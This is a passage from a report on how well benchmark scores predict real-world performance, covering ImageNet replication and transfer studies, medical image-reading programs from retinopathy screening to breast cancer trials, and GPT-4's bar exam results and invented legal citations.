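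The choice of photographs mattered more. For each candidate, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category. They then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Change from the original top-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
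| At least 0.7 for every photograph | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing how strictly the makers chose clear examples thus moved the average score by 14 points, about the whole range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet. As few as ten workers judged some photographs, so the new set matched the original only approximately, and its photographs may have been less clear than the figures suggest. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, in the same way, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, so the new ImageNet photographs were probably still easy for people.

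### Why the order can survive when the scores fall

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this pattern. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty τ and each program a skill *s*, and that the chance of a right answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a program's accuracy is

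Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every model's accuracy but keeps the models in order of skill. After Φ⁻¹ is applied to the accuracies, those on the new test set are a linear function of those on the old one. The published scores fit this well. On the rescaled axis, a strong model, PNASNet, fell from 0.95 to 0.59, and a weak one, AlexNet, fell from 0.16 to −0.15, a drop of about a third of a unit for each.

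In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines much more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. For 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, a line accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's size or its amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

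A buyer who has tested a dozen models on the new photographs can work out where the line lies and use it to predict how a thirteenth will do from its benchmark score. Without those tests, the buyer may be able to guess the models' order but can't know how far their scores will drop.

In some cases there was no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored between 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from the new one. For wildlife cameras at new sites, a linear fit accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet but only 54% among the others, and the two groups followed different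 lines.

The pattern also broke when Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the line accounted for 93%. Their mathematical explanation is that a line appears when the change in the data is not particularly related to the differences between models. If some models rely on exactly the features that change, they lose more accuracy than the rest.

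*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data is noisy and there are many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data.

### Household objects in odd positions

The rebuilt test set still contained photographs that people had chosen to post online. Photographers often show a chair upright, from the front and in a room, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to avoid such habits. They paid crowdworkers to photograph objects in their own homes and told them which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to stand. A chair might lie on its back, or a teapot might sit on a bed. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

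On the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, a drop about four times as large as the one on the rebuilt test. As before, models that scored higher on ImageNet generally scored higher on ObjectNet, and Miller and colleagues cite later work that found a straight-line relation there too.

Part of the drop came from clutter. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, pointed out that many ObjectNet photographs contain several objects, whereas ImageNet photographs more often show one. Borji drew a box around the right object in 18,574 photographs and tested models on only that part. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Some labels were also wrong, and some objects were hard for people to recognise. But even if the best published scores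 rose by 30 points, accuracy on ObjectNet would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. In a pilot study by ObjectNet's makers, people named about 95% of the objects, but they were allowed to list everything they saw in the photograph.

As with the language challenge sets, a typical user would see a smaller loss than the 40-to-45-point drop. A robot that tidies bedrooms might lose nearly that much, but a program that sorts a shop's product photographs would probably lose much less.

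### What ImageNet training did for other tasks

ImageNet's greatest practical success came from models that developers trained further. A network that has learned to name 1,000 kinds of object has also learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, which helps with other work. Developers put ImageNet networks into systems that draw a box around each object (object detection) or mark the pixels that belong to it (segmentation). Much of computer vision came to rely on this method, and many researchers made a ranking forecast by assuming that a better ImageNet model would also be better for other tasks.

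Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested it with 16 networks and 12 sets of images, including food, birds, cars, flowers and textures. They used each network in three ways and compared its ImageNet score with its average result on the 12 sets:

- **Fixed features:** they kept the network as it was and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The correlation was 0.99.
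- **Fine-tuning the whole network:** the correlation was 0.96.
- **Training from scratch:** they took only the network's design and discarded what it had learned from ImageNet. The correlation was 0.55.

Every network was trained on the new categories, so these figures test whether ImageNet scores predict how networks rank on other image sets, not whether a network that scores 80% on ImageNet will also score 80% on birds. ImageNet scores predicted the ranking very well. Fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and image set, but the gain was tiny on cars and aircraft. The best network reached 93.3% on cars with ImageNet training and 92.7% without it.

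The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all the networks in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used versions that other developers had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used training settings that changed the ImageNet score by less than one point but made the features much less useful for other images. A developer who chose the published network with the highest ImageNet score could therefore have started with a worse network for a new task.

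### Pictures taken for a practical purpose

Like ImageNet, all 12 of those image sets came largely or wholly from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the test on six sets collected for practical or scientific work. They fine-tuned 19 models, with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83%, and searched for good training settings for each.

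The first column of figures below is the rank correlation with ImageNet across all 19 models. The other two cover only the 14 models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, the ones a developer would seriously consider. The last column shows how many points a model gained on the new task for each extra point on ImageNet, with every measure on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Images | Rank correlation, all models | Correlation, models above 70% | Gain per ImageNet point |
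|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at wildlife cameras | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Retinas, graded for diabetic damage | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseased cassava leaves | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use from satellites | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

ImageNet scores could still separate very weak models from good ones, but they were little help in choosing among good ones. On the wildlife camera images, VGG-16, a 2014 design, scored 75.9%, while EfficientNet B4, from 2019, scored 73.5% despite being ten points ahead on ImageNet.

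Correlations tend to shrink when the range of models is narrower, so the third column partly reflects the cut at 70%. But the cut can't explain everything, because Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 with the same procedure. The models also had room to improve on every dataset except the satellite images, where most scored above 99%. On the retinal images, more training data, larger pictures and more varied colours and angles improved the results, while a deeper network did not. Teams gained more from working on such changes than from switching to the latest ImageNet leader.

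Fang and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in where the images come from. Web photographs of birds and food have much in common with ImageNet, whereas camera traps photograph whatever triggers them. But visual similarity alone doesn't explain the results. Microscope images look the least like ImageNet by their measure, yet an extra point on ImageNet brought the largest gain on them. The gain was close to zero for cassava leaves, even though those images are ordinary photographs.

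Results on the six practical sets predicted each other better than ImageNet scores did. For five of the six, a model's average result on the other sets added information beyond its ImageNet score. Results on the wildlife camera set had a rank correlation of 0.93 with that average, compared with 0.58 with ImageNet scores. A developer with a new practical task would therefore do better to look at results on several other practical tasks, even quite different ones.

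### Models that learn from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their accompanying text on the web. To classify a photograph, it compares it with a written description of each category and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI reported that CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 72.3% on ObjectNet. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet had the same ImageNet score but scored only 32.6% on ObjectNet.

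The two models tied on the benchmark but scored 40 points apart on the odd photographs, which shows how badly a ranking forecast can fail when models have learned in different ways. CLIP had seen a much wider range of images and could not have learned patterns specific to ImageNet's training photographs. The steady lines in the earlier studies came mostly from models that shared the same training data.

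CLIP models also did well on the practical tasks after Fang and colleagues fine-tuned them. The largest beat every ImageNet-trained model on all six datasets. On the wildlife camera images, it scored 83.2%, compared with 78.5% for the best ImageNet-trained model. Some of its lead came from using larger images. When Fang and colleagues compared networks of the same design, training on captions helped on the wildlife camera images but not on every dataset.

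*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, late 2026) reviews programs that map damaged buildings after earthquakes, storms and floods. It reports that these programs, including recent models trained on large collections of satellite images, still struggle with disasters and regions absent from their training data. It also criticises ranking programs by one overall score.

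Part of the trouble is that the published tests set different tasks. One widely used set sorts buildings into four levels of damage, from none to destroyed. Another scheme has a "possibly damaged" level, which describes the annotator's uncertainty more than the state of the building. Some tests score single pixels and others whole buildings. After a real disaster, the only images available may come from radar, and there may be none from before the event. An emergency service that picks the top-scoring program on one of these tests may be choosing it for a task that rarely comes up in practice.

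## Medical image reading: from test sets to clinics

Since 2016, researchers have reported many programs that read the medical images in test sets about as well as specialists do, and clinics have tried some of them on patients. An eye-screening program from Google kept most of its accuracy in Thailand but gave no result for about a fifth of the photographs. Some chest X-ray programs scored well partly because they could tell which hospital an image came from. Radiologists are still in demand ten years after a well-known forecast that deep learning would overtake them. In breast screening, a large randomised trial in Sweden bore out the earlier test results.

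### Eye photographs: scores near the maximum

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and specialists check the photographs for leaking or blocked vessels.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network at Google on 128,175 retinal photographs. They tested it on 9,963 others from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. The network had to identify "referable" disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina. The researchers checked its answers against the majority verdict of seven or eight eye doctors.

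Medical tests need two scores because they can fail in two ways. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. The program gives each photograph a number between 0 and 1, and its users choose the cut-off above which they refer the patient. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for two cut-offs:

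| Cut-off | Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (few false alarms) | American | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Higher (few false alarms) | French | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Lower (few missed cases) | American | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Lower (few missed cases) | French | 96.1% | 93.9% |

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs in one number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), and the area under it equals the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The program's AUC was 0.991 on the American photographs and 0.990 on the French ones.

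Even with such scores, many referrals would be unnecessary. About 8% of the American photographs showed referable disease. Out of 1,000 photographs, the lower cut-off would flag about 76 of the 78 diseased cases and about 61 healthy ones.

These figures also exclude 1,158 American photographs, about 12% of the total, that the doctors had judged not fully readable. Patients with unreadable photographs still need an answer, so Gulshan and colleagues ran a second analysis that counted these photographs as cases to refer. Specificity at the lower cut-off fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. Only three of the French photographs were unreadable, so that test set could hardly have revealed this drop.

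### Eleven clinics in Thailand

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients and aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity. They usually emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results.

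Google's program could in principle give a result within ten minutes, with what its developers called "human specialist level" accuracy. The hope of giving patients a specialist-quality result during their visit rested on a forecast that the program would perform at the same level in clinics. To test that forecast, Google's researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they watched nurses use the program and interviewed them.

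Screening went faster when the program worked, but the program rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had set a quality threshold to avoid grading images too poor to judge. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and many of their images fell below the threshold. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing them. The program also ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections held up the queue. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in two hours.

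Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for anyone without a car or paid time off, and nurses resented it when they thought the eyes looked healthy. The researchers later changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

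None of these problems would have lowered the program's AUC, which Gulshan and colleagues had calculated only on readable photographs. Rejecting poor images probably protected the program's accuracy by excluding cases it was more likely to get wrong.

### Accuracy in later studies

Accuracy held up well in the clinic. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The deep learning program's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both.

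That study looked for more advanced disease than the 2016 test had. A closer comparison comes from *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), which used 25,326 readable photographs from Thailand's screening programme. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the program had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, close to its 2016 results. The human graders had a specificity of 98% but missed about a quarter of the cases.

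Better detection only helps patients who then get treatment. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) described the prospective Thai study's benefits, such as more patients keeping their referral appointments, as "implied but unproven". Randomised trials elsewhere have since supported the idea that AI screening improves attendance. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human grader, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026).

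Unreadable photographs remained a problem. By 2025, Google's program had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537. Among readable photographs, the program's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%, and the few cases it under-graded still received a grade high enough for referral. These figures may somewhat overstate the program's accuracy, because the sample included only images on which three graders could agree. The program rejected 20.9% of the photographs as unreadable, while the graders rejected 13.1%. For patients over 60, the program rejected 32.5%.

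Good results for one program are weak evidence that another will perform well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that the sensitivities of several programs reading photographs for an Indian public health project ranged from 59.7% to 97.7%.

### Hinton's forecast and CheXNet

In November 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hinton had helped build AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and he based his forecast more on general progress in image recognition than on any medical test.

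A year later, a study seemed to support him. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and described its performance as "radiologist-level". They compared it with four radiologists on 420 images using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged cases that are real). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442.

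Rajpurkar and colleagues measured agreement between readers, since nobody had independently established which patients had pneumonia. They scored each reader against the other four, so a radiologist's result depended partly on agreeing with CheXNet. The low scores across all readers show how often they disagreed.

The conditions also differed from a radiologist's usual work. Readers saw only a front view of the chest, though Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. The readers had no patient history either, and a fever and cough can change how a doctor interprets the same shadow on the lung.

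### A model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, tested whether such scores would carry over to other hospitals. They trained a network with the same design as CheXNet on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. They tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana, a source not used in training.

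| Test images | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai alone, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects an unusually high score on the combined set rather than a failure to cope with a new hospital.

That score came largely from a shortcut, like the cue words in the language tests. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In the combined set, more than nine in ten pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone would correctly order most pairs of patients with and without pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that this gives an AUC of 0.861.

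Networks can easily learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an image contained enough clues by themselves.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. They then raised the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and cut it to 0.1% at the NIH. The AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who chose between the networks by test score would have picked the one that did worse at a new hospital.

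Scores could also fall without pooling. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. Its score on Indiana patients was not significantly different from its Mount Sinai score, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few for a precise comparison.

Testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the type of scanner as a clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays in the NIH collection show patients who already have a chest drain, so a network may learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients.

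### What happened to radiologists

Hinton's ten years ended in November 2026, and radiologists are still in demand. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to The New York Times. In Sweden, Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* (2026) describes breast radiology as a speciality in short supply.

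In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI, up from 20% in 2018. But radiologists mostly use it for particular findings, and a test like CheXNet's covers a small part of their job. They also compare a scan with earlier ones, notice problems that nobody asked about, advise other doctors on which scan to order, and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images.

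Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That narrower forecast has partly come true, since programs now match or beat specialists at some well-defined image-reading tasks. The advice to stop training radiologists also required that reading images be most of their work and that the amount of work stay the same.

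### Breast screening: a forecast that held

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google program on old screening mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. They knew from biopsies and later records which women had developed cancer. The program missed a smaller share of cancers than the radiologists who had originally read the mammograms, by 2.7 percentage points in Britain and 9.4 in the United States. It also reduced the share of false alarms, by 1.2 points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States.

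McKinney and colleagues then simulated changing British practice so that a second radiologist would read a mammogram only if the program disagreed with the first radiologist. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the second reader had 88% less work. This implied a forecast that AI could take over most second readings without more missed cancers.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested that idea on women attending screening, though with a different program, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked for them.

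| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The reduction in readings almost exactly matches the British simulation, where AI cut the second reader's work by 88%, or 44% of all readings. Some of this agreement is luck, since the two schemes chose mammograms for a second reading in different ways.

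Finding more cancers at screening is not clearly a benefit. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Bad Medicine Even Worse* argues that mammograms already reveal many tumours that would never have become life-threatening, and a more sensitive program might find more of them. It would then score better while exposing more women to needless treatment.

The number of interval cancers can help show whether screening is catching dangerous tumours earlier or only finding more harmless ones. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Finding more harmless tumours would not change this number, but catching dangerous tumours earlier should reduce it.

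The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, and the announcement *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, carried by ecancer, attributes the difference to AI. The numbers are too small to establish that. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, which is compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was appreciably worse than double reading, and it was not. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial* also reports 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging but based on even fewer cases. Whether fewer women will die of breast cancer remains unknown.

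### Why mammography transferred better

The Thai eye program and the breast programs both stayed accurate on new patients, so accuracy alone does not explain why breast screening went more smoothly. One difference is how staff make the images. In mammography units, trained radiographers use dedicated X-ray machines and take the same standard views of every woman. The Thai nurses photographed eyes between other duties, in whatever light the room had, and through pupils of varying width.

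The programs also had different roles. In Sweden, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and could overrule the software's doubtful marks, so women did not have to travel to another hospital when the software failed. In Thailand, the program's result initially determined whether a patient needed a further appointment, and patients whose photographs it rejected were referred too.

The breast tests also had better answers to check against. McKinney and colleagues could look up who had developed cancer, including women whom the original radiologists had cleared. CheXNet's test measured only how closely its readings agreed with those of radiologists. Many of the labels in Zech's data came from software that searched written reports for mentions of pneumonia.

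Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and hospitals elsewhere may not get the Swedish results. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads a screening mammogram. A clinic there might find more cancers with the same software, but it could not expect 44% fewer readings, because it has no second reading to drop.

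## The bar exam and legal work

Almost every American state requires law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise. In December 2022 two researchers forecast that a language model would soon pass the multiple-choice part, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did so within months. Many people then assumed that a model that could pass could also do a lawyer's work. Later evidence on that assumption comes from trials with law students, court decisions about invented cases and a demanding test of legal research.

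### An early forecast that came true

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most states now use, takes twelve hours and is worth up to 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays and two performance tests. In each performance test, candidates use a supplied file of facts and legal sources to draft a document such as a memo.

In one sample multiple-choice question, a man whose car was hit by a train is suing the railroad. A woman who lives near the crossing did not see the accident, but she will testify that the train always sounds its whistle there. Candidates must decide whether the court can hear her evidence, and why. (It can, as evidence of a routine practice.)

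*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) tested GPT-3.5, a model closely related to the first ChatGPT, on the exam's multiple-choice questions. Across 107 practice exams with different instructions and settings, the best combination scored 50.3%, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. Bommarito and Katz concluded that a language model would probably pass this part of the exam "in the near future", and elsewhere estimated that this would take 0 to 18 months.

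GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that it got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right. They also gave it the essays and performance tests, which the forecast had not covered, and calculated a total score of 297. The pass mark is between 260 and 273, depending on the state. OpenAI checked the questions against GPT-4's training data and found no sign that the model had seen them.

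This trend forecast was correct, but it was easier than most in this report because it concerned the same exam and required no assumptions about how the models would perform on other tasks. Bommarito and Katz had seen scores rise quickly from one GPT model to the next and expected the rise to continue. The 18-month window was also wide, so we can learn little from one success about how precise such forecasts usually are.

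GPT-4's pass on the bar exam is hard to dispute. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) repeated the multiple-choice part, and GPT-4 scored 75.6%. In a state with a pass mark of 270, GPT-4 would still have passed even if the graders had given its written answers 27 points too many out of 200.

### The "top 10%" claim

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored "around the top 10% of test takers" on the bar exam. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so researchers used a chart from Illinois, whose exam was similar at the time, to estimate the percentile. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

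Martínez objected that most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), 68% of candidates passed a recent July exam in Illinois, compared with 43% in February. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's reported scores with those of other groups. "Written" covers the essays and the performance tests.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (percentile) | Multiple choice | Written |
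|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

No official table exists for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated their scores with a normal curve, which requires a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so the mean for the whole exam is 2 × 143.8 = 287.6. Martínez derived the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the share of candidates who miss it, using

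σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*,

where *x* is the pass mark, μ is the mean and *z* is the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of candidates falls. His percentile table implies a σ of about 35.5 points. OpenAI reported a total of 298 for GPT-4, so

*z* = (298 − 287.6) / 35.5 ≈ 0.293, and Φ(0.293) ≈ 0.615.

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, as in the ImageNet model above. GPT-4 therefore beat about 62% of first-time candidates.

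To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 61.5% of first-timers, and about 31% of first-timers scored below 270, so it beat (0.615 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 44%, of those who passed. Martínez reports the 45th percentile in his table and results section but the 48th in his abstract. The lower figure is probably right, because his longer table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300.

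Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are unusually weak. GPT-4's percentile among everyone who sits the exam in a year would fall between the February and July figures. The comparison with people who passed doesn't test OpenAI's claim, which was about test takers, not lawyers.

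The written scores are less certain than any of these percentiles suggest. Official graders use a detailed marking guide and first mark 30 anonymous practice essays to make sure they agree. Two of the study's own authors graded GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers by real candidates. They also gave GPT-4 the parts of each question one at a time, lightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers. Other lawyers checked samples and gave marks at least as high, but Martínez notes they had no official guide either. If GPT-4's true written score were nine points lower, it would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on that half.

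### From the exam to the office

*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, an announcement from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, said the model could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". This is a level forecast that goes well beyond the exam. Katz and colleagues were more careful in their paper. They welcomed a "legal force multiplier" but warned that GPT-4 could still invent sources and misread facts, and advised keeping people involved.

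Martínez gives several reasons why a bar exam score might be a poor guide to legal work. The exam tests general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and half of it is multiple choice, which is unlike a lawyer's daily work. People take the exam without books, while a model has been trained on a vast amount of text. GPT-4 also did worse on the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do.

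Trials with law students test this more directly, although they measure what people can do with a model, not what the model can do alone. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task. If GPT-4 had been better at these tasks than nine in ten new lawyers, most students could have improved their work a great deal by handing in its answers.

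A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), found gains in both speed and quality. It assigned 127 students to work with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that looks up sources first. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but more invented material. Those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

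The difference between the trials suggests that newer models and access to legal sources made AI more useful to law students. But the two trials used different tasks and students, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Neither trial is evidence that a model could do the work unsupervised, because in both a student decided what to keep.

### Cases that do not exist

American lawyers usually support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model can invent a case and cite it with plausible names and a volume number. The multiple-choice part of the bar exam cannot reveal this failure because candidates cite nothing, and the performance tests supply the sources candidates need.

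The best-known example came three months after GPT-4's release, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the judge pointed out that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law.'"

Controlled tests can measure how often this kind of error occurs. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave false answers to 58% of questions about federal court cases, and Llama 2 to 88%. Companies that sell legal software responded with tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database of real cases and gives the results to the model. This helps, but when Magesh and other researchers tested leading commercial tools of this kind, they still found errors in 17% to 33% of queries, according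 to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These errors include invented cases, false statements of law, and real cases that do not support the claim.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has collected court decisions about such errors since April 2025. His database had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

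Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures because nobody knows how many court filings involved AI. American state courts alone receive about 20 million civil cases a year. Charlotin also counts only cases in which a court discussed the problem and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. His count therefore leaves out errors that no judge or opponent noticed and errors that a lawyer caught before filing. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered".

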